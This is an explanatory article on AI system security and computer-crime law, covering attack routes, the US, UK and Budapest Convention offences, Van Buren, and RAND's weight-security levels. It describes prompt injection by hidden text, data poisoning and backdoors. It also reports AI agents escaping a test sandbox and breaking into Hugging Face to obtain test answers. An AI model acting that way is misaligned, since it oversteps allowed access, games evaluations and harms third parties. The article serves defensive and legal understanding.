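# Laws and technical defences against unauthorised intrusion into AI systems

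## The parts of an AI system and the ways an intruder can reach them

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with AI systems. An AI system is a model together with the software, data, hardware and interfaces through which people use it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted until the model does its task well. Predictive models sort or score things, for example by marking an email as spam. Generative models, including the large language models behind chatbots, produce text, images or code.

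Research on AI security began before chatbots. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early researchers worked mostly on inputs that fool image classifiers and on corrupted training data, when a model was usually one small component of a larger program. Since about 2020, general-purpose models have moved into software development, customer service and data analysis, so a single compromise can now spread through a whole organisation. The paper uses "AI security" broadly, to include the use of AI to strengthen cyber defences. Protection against intrusion is narrower and concerns people, and now software agents, who have no right to enter, copy or alter an AI system.

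In a hypothetical example, a hospital's emergency department uses a triage assistant. A nurse types in a patient's symptoms, the system fetches the hospital's guidelines and the patient's record, and a language model proposes how urgently a doctor should see the patient. The hospital rents the model from a developer, which runs it on cloud servers. The developer has fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on several years of the hospital's triage notes.

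### What there is to protect

The weights are the most valuable part of an AI system. RAND, an American research organisation, described them in 2024 as the crown jewels of a developer's work, because they are the product of its spending on data, algorithms and computing. They are stored as files, which a server loads into the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that run models, to answer queries. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help.

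Developers usually train models on purpose-built clusters that they configure closely. The weights are more exposed once a model is serving customers. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in accelerator memory, developers then run copies on rented accelerators, in shared data centres and in many regions, and the weights stay the same across millions of requests. A thief therefore has many places to try, and a stolen copy does not quickly go out of date.

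For the general stage of training, developers gather enormous quantities of text and images from the public web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 520 billion parameters. Some publishers of web datasets distribute only a list of addresses, so the content at an address can change after the list is published. Fine-tuning data, such as the hospital's notes, is far smaller and often confidential, and traces of it can survive in the weights. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the American non-profit MITRE, concludes that once exposure to health records has changed a model, its owner must treat the model itself as sensitive, because someone may be able to extract the records by questioning it.

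More ordinary software surrounds the weights: the files that package the model, the inference engine that runs it, and the code that connects it to the hospital's databases. Few organisations write all of this themselves. Kressel and colleagues observe that training costs lead most organisations to acquire models from elsewhere, with little or no way of determining the risk. A running engine also holds temporary data. *AgenTEE* (2026), a design for protecting agents on small devices, lists among the assets to protect the key-value cache, where a language model keeps intermediate results. In the triage assistant, this cache would hold material derived from the patient's record.

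The query interface is the only part that a developer deliberately opens to outsiders. A customer sends text and receives an answer, sometimes with the probabilities the model assigned to other possible words. Developers often precede the customer's text with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer does not see. Some companies regard these prompts as trade secrets.

Many systems also give the model tools. An agent is a program that passes a model's output to other software, such as a browser, a database or an email client, and returns the results to the model for the next step. Tools need credentials, such as passwords, access tokens and keys to other services. The triage assistant, for example, can read patient records and may be able to reorder the waiting list. An intruder who gains control of an agent can reach everything its credentials open, without access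 to the model's weights. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends short-lived credentials tied to a single task.

The developer's know-how is the hardest asset to secure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. It reports that from 2012 to 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year, which gives an idea of what this knowledge is worth. Model weights stay on servers that the developer can count, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and researchers' memories, and it can leak in a conversation at a conference. The experts consulted for the paper thought such human channels highly feasible for attackers of every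 class, from amateurs to states.

### Four routes in

Security specialists sort harm to a computer system by three properties. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, apply them to AI as follows:

- Confidentiality means that weights, training data, users' inputs and the model's outputs stay secret.
- Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the weights, the data or the infrastructure.
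- Availability means that the system works when people need it.

NIST AI 100-2, a report by Vassilev and colleagues, is the current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks by the kind of model, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's goal may be to compromise availability, integrity or privacy. Vassilev and colleagues write "privacy" where other security specialists write "confidentiality", because researchers in this area use the word for leaks of the model as well as of personal data. For generative models they add a fourth goal, misuse. They deliberately leave out attacks on the platform underneath the model, which they consider a matter for traditional cybersecurity.

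An intruder can break into the infrastructure by stealing an employee's password, exploiting a flaw in the cloud software or bribing an administrator, and then copy the model's weights. This requires no knowledge of machine learning. If a hospital rents the model, the break-in happens on the developer's servers, so the hospital may learn of it only if the developer tells it. The intruder gets the rented model and the version fine-tuned for the hospital, including any traces of patients' notes it contains. With the same access, he could also alter the model or shut it down. An outsider could make the system unavailable by flooding the data centre with traffic, forcing nurses to go back to paper.

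An attacker can copy a model through its permitted interface without breaking in. The attacker sends many queries, records the answers, and uses them to calculate some of the weights or to train an imitation. Vassilev and colleagues call this model extraction. A rival vendor with an ordinary account could submit a few hundred thousand invented patients to the triage assistant and train its own product on the replies. Queries can also expose the training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set, and for a patient with a rare disease that alone may be revealing. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), an article on responding to such incidents, points out that in model extraction the attacker uses the system as its designers intended, but more heavily and more cleverly. An investigator will therefore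 find customer traffic in the logs and have to argue about its purpose.

Hostile inputs make a model behave wrongly without changing its weights. Against a predictive model, the attacker uses an adversarial example, an input altered in ways that are often too slight for a person to notice. Against a language model, the attacker uses prompt injection, which works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The attacker may be the user or a third party who plants text where the system will later fetch it. For example, a patient might bring a referral letter containing a line in white type on a white background that tells the model to rate the case as most urgent. The nurse would see a normal letter and might not know why the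 model's answer was wrong. A different hidden line might cause the agent to send other patients' records to an outside address, or to start a task so long that no answer arrives.

An intruder can also tamper with a system before it is deployed, sometimes months before. In data poisoning, the intruder changes training data in order to change the finished model. This can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Someone who can edit the hospital's old notes might mark chest-pain cases as minor wherever a certain phrase occurs, and fine-tuning would then teach the assistant that rule. The backdoor may also come from the developer's base model, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning. Security tools can flag a changed line of code, but Banerjee and Aarne explain that they can't do the same for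 a poisoned model, because the change is part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious mark.

The table matches each route with the property it mainly violates. The last column gives the NIST taxonomy's categories and identification numbers.

| Route | What the intruder needs | Property chiefly violated | Also at risk | Place in NIST AI 100-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into the infrastructure | Access to servers, accounts or staff | Confidentiality | Integrity, availability | Outside the taxonomy |
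| Copying through the permitted interface | Permission to send queries | Confidentiality | Later attacks become easier | Privacy compromise (.03): model extraction (.031), membership inference (.033) |
| Hostile inputs | Permission to send queries, or control of a document that the system fetches | Integrity | Confidentiality, availability | Integrity violation (.02): evasion (.022), direct prompt injection (.018), indirect prompt injection (.015) |
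| Tampering before deployment | Control of training data, or of a model that others will use | Integrity | Confidentiality, availability | Integrity violation (.02): data poisoning (.013), backdoor poisoning (.023); supply chain attack (.05): model poisoning (.051) |

The numbering in the NIST index needs a little care. The index lists model extraction only under predictive models, although Vassilev and colleagues also discuss it for language models. In June 2025 NIST posted a notice on the report's web page of an error on the page where the index begins. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, compared the main frameworks on seven dimensions and rated NIST's coverage as partial on six of them. They rated their own framework as complete on all seven, but a vendor can be expected to rate its own work favourably. Still, Vassilev and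 colleagues call their list a starting point and say that security research on agents is in its early stages.

The routes differ more in what defenders can prove. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine learning algorithms, and that researchers have proved limits on how well some common defences can ever work. The evidence for defences against extraction, hostile inputs and poisoning therefore comes mostly from tests, and a new attack can overturn it.

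### Intrusion, misuse and open release

A permitted user who misuses a model is not necessarily an intruder. Suppose a member of the public talks a chatbot into giving instructions for a poison. Vassilev and colleagues would class this as misuse enablement, and the trick itself, a jailbreak, as a form of direct prompting. An intruder might use the same technique, so it is more useful to ask what the person had no right to do than how he did it. This user broke the rules of use, but he was allowed to send queries and took nothing that belonged to the developer or to another user. If he uses the same jailbreak to extract the hidden system prompt or another patient's record, he has copied something without permission, and that is intrusion. Model extraction is also intrusion, even though it begins with a valid account.

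Using AI to hack other targets is also distinct from intruding into an AI system. A criminal who has a chatbot write a convincing email to the hospital's payroll office is using AI to attack the hospital, without involving the triage assistant. Legal 500 likewise distinguishes attacks that use AI from attacks on an organisation's AI resources. One incident can involve both. Gekker and colleagues list among their priorities the study of AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on. In such an attack, the AI runs on the target and is also the intruder's tool or the intruder itself.

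Some developers publish their weights deliberately. Downloading them under the developer's terms is not theft, and the weights are no longer secret. Integrity remains a concern, because a stranger can post an altered copy under a familiar name. Publication also affects closed models. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can develop hostile inputs on an open model, where they can see everything, and that some of those inputs then work on closed ones. Theft, like publication, lets others run the weights. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that stolen weights might come without any of the mitigations that apply to open models, and that thieves would lack the reputational, legal and commercial reasons that developers have for deploying a model safely.

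### The kinds of law involved

Criminal law punishes people who enter computers or alter data without authority. It applies well to the use of a stolen password, but less well to extraction, because the attacker had an account. It is also unclear whether someone who hides a line in a referral letter has "accessed" anything.

Security duties apply to those who build and supply AI systems, and sometimes to those who use them. These duties may require protection in advance or a report after a breach. Many reporting laws were written when a breach meant stolen personal records. If someone poisons the triage model or extracts its weights, it may be unclear whether the hospital has to notify anyone, according to Legal 500. In the United States, several regulators might still take an interest in the same incident, each under its own rules. Contracts fill part of the gap if they require the developer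 to help the hospital with an investigation.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, face special duties in some places because a stolen model could harm people who never dealt with the developer, and ordinary customer contracts don't cover that harm. Other rules control which countries may receive advanced chips or weights, which customers may use a powerful model, and which employees may work near it. These duties and rules mostly fall on the developer, but an access rule could also affect the hospital by preventing the developer from serving it.

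## When access to an AI system is unauthorised in criminal law

Laws on theft and trespass fit computer crime badly, because someone who copies a file does not deprive the owner of it. The US Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) recounts how Congress passed the first federal computer-crime statute in 1984 to address this problem, after a series of well-publicised hackings. Copying model weights raises the same difficulty, since the developer still has the model. Computer-crime laws therefore punish the entry itself, and the guilt of someone who intrudes into an AI system usually depends on whether they had permission to do what they did.

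### The offences in three texts

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which govinfo, the US government's publishing site, carries in full. Two of its offences cover most attacks on AI systems:

- The access offence, section 1030(a)(2): a person intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds authorised access, and thereby obtains information from a protected computer.
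- The damage offence, section 1030(a)(5)(A): a person knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code or command, and as a result intentionally causes damage, without authorisation, to a protected computer.

In practice, a protected computer is any computer that connects to the internet. "Damage" means an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. The definition doesn't cover confidentiality, so a thief who copies weights without altering anything commits the access offence but not the damage offence. A first access offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for commercial gain or the information was worth more than $5,000. A frontier model's weights are surely worth more than that. The damage offence carries up to ten years if it causes one of several listed harms, such as a loss of $5,000.

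The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* puts more weight on what the offender knew. Under section 1, a person is guilty if he causes a computer to perform any function, intends to secure access to a program or data, and knows that the access is unauthorised. He doesn't have to succeed in getting access. The computer he causes to act can be his own, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, a guide for prosecutors. The maximum sentence is two years. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation, or is reckless about impairing it, and carries up to ten years. Section 3ZA allows a life sentence for acts that cause or risk serious damage to human welfare or national security.

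The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), or Budapest Convention, requires the states that join it to create offences in their own law. Article 2 covers access to all or part of a computer system "without right", and Article 3 covers the interception of private transmissions. Article 4 covers damaging, deleting or altering data, and Article 5 covers serious hindrance of a system's functioning. Article 6 covers making, selling or possessing hacking tools or passwords with the intent that someone use them for one of the other crimes. States have some discretion and may, for example, limit illegal access to cases in which the intruder infringed a security measure.

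### Van Buren and the gate test

Until 2021, American appeals courts disagreed about what it means to exceed authorised access. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, counted four courts that applied the phrase to anyone who used permitted access for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaching a policy or terms of service. Three others applied it only to users who got past a technical barrier.

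Nathan Van Buren was a police sergeant in Georgia with a valid login to a licence plate database. In an FBI sting, a man offered him about $5,000 to look up a plate, and he did, although his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

The dispute was over the word "so" in the CFAA, which says that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information that he "is not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to mean "in those circumstances", so that any stated limit on a user's purpose would have counted. The majority took it to mean "by using a computer that he is authorised to access". On this view, an employee who may open Folder Y commits no offence by taking information from it for a bad reason, but he does commit one by obtaining information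 from Folder X, which is closed to him. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", where "up" means open, and applied the same test to outsiders who enter the computer as a whole.

The majority also reasoned that, under the government's reading, anyone who read the news on a work computer against company policy would be a criminal. Guilt would also depend on whether an employer happened to word its policy as a limit on access or on use. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that people are entitled to information only when they have proper grounds for obtaining it.

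In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press cites the law professor Orin Kerr, who thought the footnote might even mean that breaking a technical barrier is not always enough to make access unauthorised. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* also concludes that the Court rejected limits based on purpose but did not adopt a purely technical test. This uncertainty matters a good deal for AI systems, because developers restrict their users through code, through contracts and by training models to refuse.

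### Five cases

Before the Supreme Court's ruling, Siva Kumar and colleagues assessed eight attacks on a machine learning service under the damage offence and under both the broad and narrow readings of the access offence. They assumed the attacker was a legitimate user who knew nothing about the model's internals and had agreed to terms like Google's, which forbid reverse engineering and interference with the service. They correctly predicted that the Court would choose the narrow reading.

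| Attack | Access offence, narrow reading | Access offence, broad reading | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion (altering an input to get a wrong answer) | No | No | No |
| Model inversion (recovering private features of the training data) | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference | No | Possible | No |
| Model extraction | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming (making a model do a task its developer did not intend) | No | Yes | Yes |
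| Data poisoning | No | Possible | Yes |
| Tampering with a model as others download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting flaws in the surrounding software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Since *Van Buren*, the narrow column is the better guide, and there no attack that uses only queries is an access offence. But the ratings are predictions rather than court rulings, and they predate assistants that read web pages and use tools.

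The easiest case is an outsider who logs in to the developer's servers with a stolen password and copies the triage model's weights. He enters on purpose, has no permission of his own, and obtains information. Under the British Act, he causes the server to copy data without consent, and he knows he lacks it. A state that criminalises access only when it infringes a security measure could still convict him, because a password is such a measure.

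Suppose an engineer at an AI developer copies a model's weights and takes them to a rival. If his account could open the folder, he was authorised to access it, and under *Van Buren* his motive is irrelevant. The developer could sue him for breach of contract or use trade secret law, but he would commit the CFAA's access offence only if he also took files that were off limits to him. His liability for that offence therefore depends on how narrowly the developer has set its permissions.

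The result could well be different in Britain. Section 17 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* treats displaying data, using a program and copying data to another storage medium as separate ways of securing access, and a person needs consent to access "of the kind in question". An engineer whose employer lets him run a model's weights but forbids him to copy them therefore has no consent to copy. If he copies them knowing this, he appears to meet every element of the section 1 offence.

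It is harder to say whether a user who gets a chatbot to break its rules has gained unauthorised access. The Supreme Court wrote about files, folders and databases, whereas a refusal is a tendency that the model acquired in training, so it is not a gate in the ordinary sense. Someone who obtains instructions for a poison in this way has probably not entered anything. The argument for an offence is stronger if he gets the triage assistant to fetch another patient's record from a database that his own account cannot open. His lawyer could reply that the hospital chose to give the assistant credentials that did open it. In Britain, the court would have to decide whether permission to send queries included permission to obtain that kind of output.

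The damage offence might also apply to a jailbreak, though the reasoning is shaky. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that reprogramming a model is damage, because the special queries are commands that impair the system's integrity, but that evasion is not, because it corrupts or deletes nothing. It is hard to see why only reprogramming impairs integrity, since neither attack changes the weights and both make the model give an output that its developer did not want.

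Planting instructions on a web page involves no contact with the victim's computer, because the assistant fetches the page itself. A prosecutor who charged the access offence would have to argue that the stranger accessed the hospital's system by means of the hospital's own assistant. The damage offence does not require access. The stranger knowingly causes the transmission of information or a command, and if the assistant reorders the waiting list as he intended, he has impaired the integrity of the hospital's data. Harms that raise the maximum sentence to ten years include a potential change to a patient's treatment. If the planted text instead makes the assistant email patients' records to him, he has impaired neither integrity nor availability, and the prosecutor would have to charge the access offence.

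The British offences fit this attack better. Section 1 requires only that a person cause a computer to perform a function with the necessary intent and knowledge, and section 3 treats causing an act as equivalent to doing it. Neither section requires the intent to concern a particular computer, so the stranger need not have known whose assistant would read his page. The prosecution would still have to prove what he intended and knew, which may be difficult if the text has an innocent explanation.

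*Van Buren* gives the most protection to a customer who only breaches terms of service. For example, a vendor that trains its own product on the triage assistant's replies has a valid account and receives only what the developer's server sends it. The Supreme Court warned that if such breaches were crimes, people who embellish a dating profile would be criminals. Some risk remains, because the Court did not rule out that a contract could create a gate. The vendor's position would also be weaker if the developer closed its account and the vendor returned under a false name. For ordinary breaches, Siva Kumar and colleagues point to civil claims for breach of contract or tortious interference. The British Act contains no gate test, and a customer who knowingly ignored a limit on the kind of access he had could conceivably commit an offence.

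### An intrusion that no human intended

In each of these cases a human decides to act, but in July 2026 agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to.

According to *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a commentary on UK law published by Mondaq, a website for articles by law firms, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computers and had switched off some of their safety filters. The models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the outside world, but they escaped through a software flaw. They then used further weaknesses to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they reached internal datasets and service credentials. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI identified the agents as its own five days later,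 and concluded that they had been looking for the solutions to the test. The commentary adds that Anthropic, another frontier developer, soon disclosed that during tests its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed.

The agents plainly had no permission to access Hugging Face's systems. Intent is harder to prove, because an agent is not a legal person and OpenAI has said that it neither instructed nor foresaw the attack. The CFAA's definition of a person includes firms, so OpenAI could in principle be a defendant, but a prosecutor would have to show that the firm itself intentionally accessed Hugging Face.

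*AI Gone Rogue* suggests a way round this through section 1030(a)(5)(B), which punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. It argues that a company might be reckless if it disables guardrails while leaving a connection to the outside. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The Mondaq commentary on UK law finds the same obstacle in section 3 of the British Act, where recklessness as to the harm is enough but the person must know that the act is unauthorised. The Budapest Convention does not solve this problem either, because Article 12 makes companies liable for poor supervision only when a natural person under their authority has committed the offence.

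Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he says a company would have to be at least reckless, meaning it was substantially certain the crime would occur and went ahead anyway. OpenAI's account, if accurate, falls well short of that standard.

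Civil liability is more contested. If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable however carefully it had trained him. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that this rule does not extend to AI agents, because they are not employees and have no legal duties. Hugging Face would have to prove negligence. Its best argument would be that OpenAI was unreasonable to relax the safeguards, but testing a less restricted model also has benefits, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Weil therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care, as the keeper of a wild animal does.

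The Mondaq commentary on UK law is less pessimistic about existing law. It argues that the familiar principles of duty, breach and causation should cope with most claims, and that employer-style liability for an agent is untested rather than excluded. Calo argues that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent, but that the next developer will find it much harder to call such an incident unforeseeable. A negligence claim would still have to rest on general tort law, because the CFAA's right to sue excludes claims for negligent software design.

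A California court may address some of these questions in a suit that the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. The non-profit argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on the state's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access one. It also cites a California rule, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

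The rule removes a defence, but it does not clearly establish the knowledge that the computer-crime law requires. It also refers to harm to the plaintiff, but Hugging Face, the company that suffered the intrusion, is not the one suing. Its chief executive said on 31 July that it would not take legal action for the time being. Some lawmakers and lawyers would rather not wait for the courts. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports a debate over whether to use the CFAA, rules from the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) or new federal legislation.

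### Good-faith researchers and safe harbours

Security researchers find flaws by doing much of what attackers do. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe researchers who copied the model behind a commercial email filter, used the copy to work out how to get past the filter, and then sent emails that did so. The US National Vulnerability Database listed the flaw, its first entry for an attack on a machine learning system. Under the broad reading of the CFAA, such work could be a crime simply because the terms of service forbade it. Siva Kumar and colleagues call strict terms a form of security theatre because serious attackers ignore them. The terms may still lead honest researchers to give up a test or keep quiet about the result.

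*Van Buren* removed much of the legal risk for researchers who only send queries. Anyone who tests whether stolen credentials work, or whether poisoned data can corrupt a live model, still faces that risk. The CFAA exempts lawful work by police and intelligence agencies, but not by researchers. In Britain, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for computer misuse, which could worry a researcher who publishes attack code. The Budapest Convention protects tools meant for "authorised testing", but only under Article 6, and an uninvited tester has no authorisation.

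The US Justice Department has reduced the risk through its charging policy. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) quotes the May 2022 version, under which federal prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant's conduct was, and was meant to be, good-faith security research. But the department can change the policy without Congress's approval, and the policy does not stop a developer from suing under the CFAA or a state from prosecuting under its own law.

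A safe harbour would give researchers firmer protection. A legislature could exempt researchers who follow set rules from liability, or a developer could promise not to sue them or close their accounts. The usual objection is that this gives attackers an excuse, since a thief who has run a hundred thousand queries against a model can claim that he was testing it.

The objection is strong against a safe harbour that depends on a person's stated intent, but weaker against one that depends on conduct others can check, such as registering the test beforehand, reporting flaws promptly and keeping no copied data. A thief who sells the weights has broken these rules whatever he claims, although he could follow them until he found something worth stealing. Strict conditions also restrict research, because a researcher who must ask the developer first can test only what the developer permits.

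In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI was conducting a security test when its agents escaped. A safe harbour based only on the purpose of the research might therefore protect a developer whose agents broke into someone else's computers during an experiment. Also requiring testers to keep their experiments off other people's systems would avoid this.

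## Who steals model weights, and the security levels meant to stop them

A conviction does not bring back a stolen model, so developers have to prevent the theft. How much protection they need depends on who wants the weights. Much of the discussion of this question uses the vocabulary of *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which sorts attackers into five classes and matches each with a level of protection.

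### Why weights come first

RAND's report covers only weights, partly because of what a thief gains from them. A thief avoids the cost of training, and the report cites reported figures of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, the thief needs only hardware and the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, and may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

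Weights are also compact considering what went into them, since a frontier model's terabytes would fit on a few hard drives. But a file of this size is easier to guard than other secrets. RAND points out that an engineer could memorise the architecture, whereas a copy of the weights has to cross a network or leave the building on a disk, where someone may notice it. Few employees need to read the full weights, so a developer can give most of them more limited access to the model.

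The theft is also irreversible. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cites press reports about models from Meta and the French developer Mistral. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) adds that thieves can remove the safety training a developer gave the model before release. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that works on protection against the most capable states.

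A stolen model may not be worth so much, partly because it ages. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report for 2012 to 2023, a rival could train an equally good model two years after the theft with an eighth of the computing power. A large model also needs expensive chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) bases several proposals for international control on the premise that large-scale inference (running a trained model) requires advanced chips, as training does. A country that could not import such chips would get less out of stolen weights.

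These doubts apply to some thieves more than others. A company that steals a model to compete with its developer would soon have to steal the next one. A criminal who wants help with computer attacks only needs a model that is good enough, and has no customers to serve. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, although the criminal would first have to find machines big enough to load it.

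The SL5 Task Force worries most about states that steal a model able to do AI research by itself. A state would need many chips to benefit fully from the theft, but if automated research were moving fast, even a few months' lead could be worth a lot. Thiergart also argues that security would still matter if China had already caught up, because close rivals would have strong reasons to sabotage each other's systems.

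### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its attacker classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. They classify operations rather than people, so a capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it attacks at random and may count as OC3 when it concentrates on one target. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it, and each security level, SL1 to SL5, includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table gives RAND's definitions with a few typical measures. The SL5 measure comes from a draft standard the SL5 Task Force published in 2026.

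| Class | People | Time and maximum budget | Examples | Matching level and some measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: multifactor authentication, access logs |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | SL2: weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
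| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months, $1 million | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees | SL3: restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, tests by an elite outside team |
| OC4 | 100 people with state resources | A year, $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4: isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, confidential computing |
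| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years, $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: a network with no outside connection |

The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5.

OC3 puts a researcher with a grudge and a valid login in the same class as a ten-person crime syndicate. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either takes about the same investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. The SL2 benchmark doesn't cover insiders, and RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

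The classes also assume that a foreign state is trying to copy the weights secretly. RAND notes that a developer's task is much harder if its own country's intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

### How RAND estimated what attackers can do

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four are familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorised code, abusing credentials, breaking access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as reading a machine's electromagnetic emissions), physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and bribing, blackmailing or planting staff. RAND left out data poisoning and most prompt injection because they are less likely to help steal weights.

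RAND normally required a documented case of real use before listing an attack vector. It also accepted a vector if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several of them testified to cases that were not public.

The estimates of feasibility come mainly from interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They scored each attack vector for each attacker class from 1 to 5. A 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point covers the next 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. RAND then showed the experts its provisional scores, asked for corrections and held workshops to debate them.

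The experts had to imagine a single operation by the most capable actor in the class against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. If a vector was a way of beating a particular defence, they assumed the company had that defence. An attack counted as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if he needed further steps to obtain them.

One of the vectors is to find and exploit a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker has not yet found or fixed. RAND's scores for the five classes are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5:

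- An amateur with a few days and $1,000 (OC1) has at most a 20 percent chance.
- A professional who works alone for several weeks (OC2) has a 20 to 40 percent chance.
- A crime syndicate with ten experts and several months (OC3) has a 60 to 80 percent chance.
- Both classes of state operation (OC4 and OC5) have a better than 80 percent chance.

RAND scores access to a large supply of zero-days as a separate vector. The scores are 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5, so a syndicate that can probably find one zero-day is unlikely to have a stock of them.

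If the syndicate used a zero-day to take over an engineer's laptop, it would still have to widen its access (another vector, on which OC3 scores 5), find a copy of the weights and move terabytes out unnoticed. Multiplying the scores for these steps would not give the probability of a theft, because an attacker who fails at one step can try a different vector.

RAND used the scores to assign defences to levels. As a rule, a defence against a vector belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on it. For zero-days that would be SL2, but the SL2 benchmark relies heavily on frequent updates and other good practice, and an update can't fix a flaw that the maker doesn't know about. Stronger defences come at SL3, where the defender assumes that attackers have zero-days, reduces the amount of software they can reach, and protects the weights with two independent layers of security. RAND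 acknowledges that it adapted the benchmarks to expert advice rather than following the rule mechanically.

The scores are rough. RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND overruled experts' claims that an attack was infeasible when known cases contradicted them. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and about OC1 to OC3, but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, so SL4 and SL5 are the least well supported. Past incidents are also less helpful for those levels, because state operations often go undiscovered for years and many never become public.

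The scores may also be out of date. RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very quickly, and finding zero-days was not among them. About a year later, Thiergart reported that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 report, expects AI models to make poorly resourced attackers more capable. If he is right, the scores for OC1 and OC2 are now too low, and a defender can no longer judge an attacker by headcount and budget.

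### From benchmarks to standards

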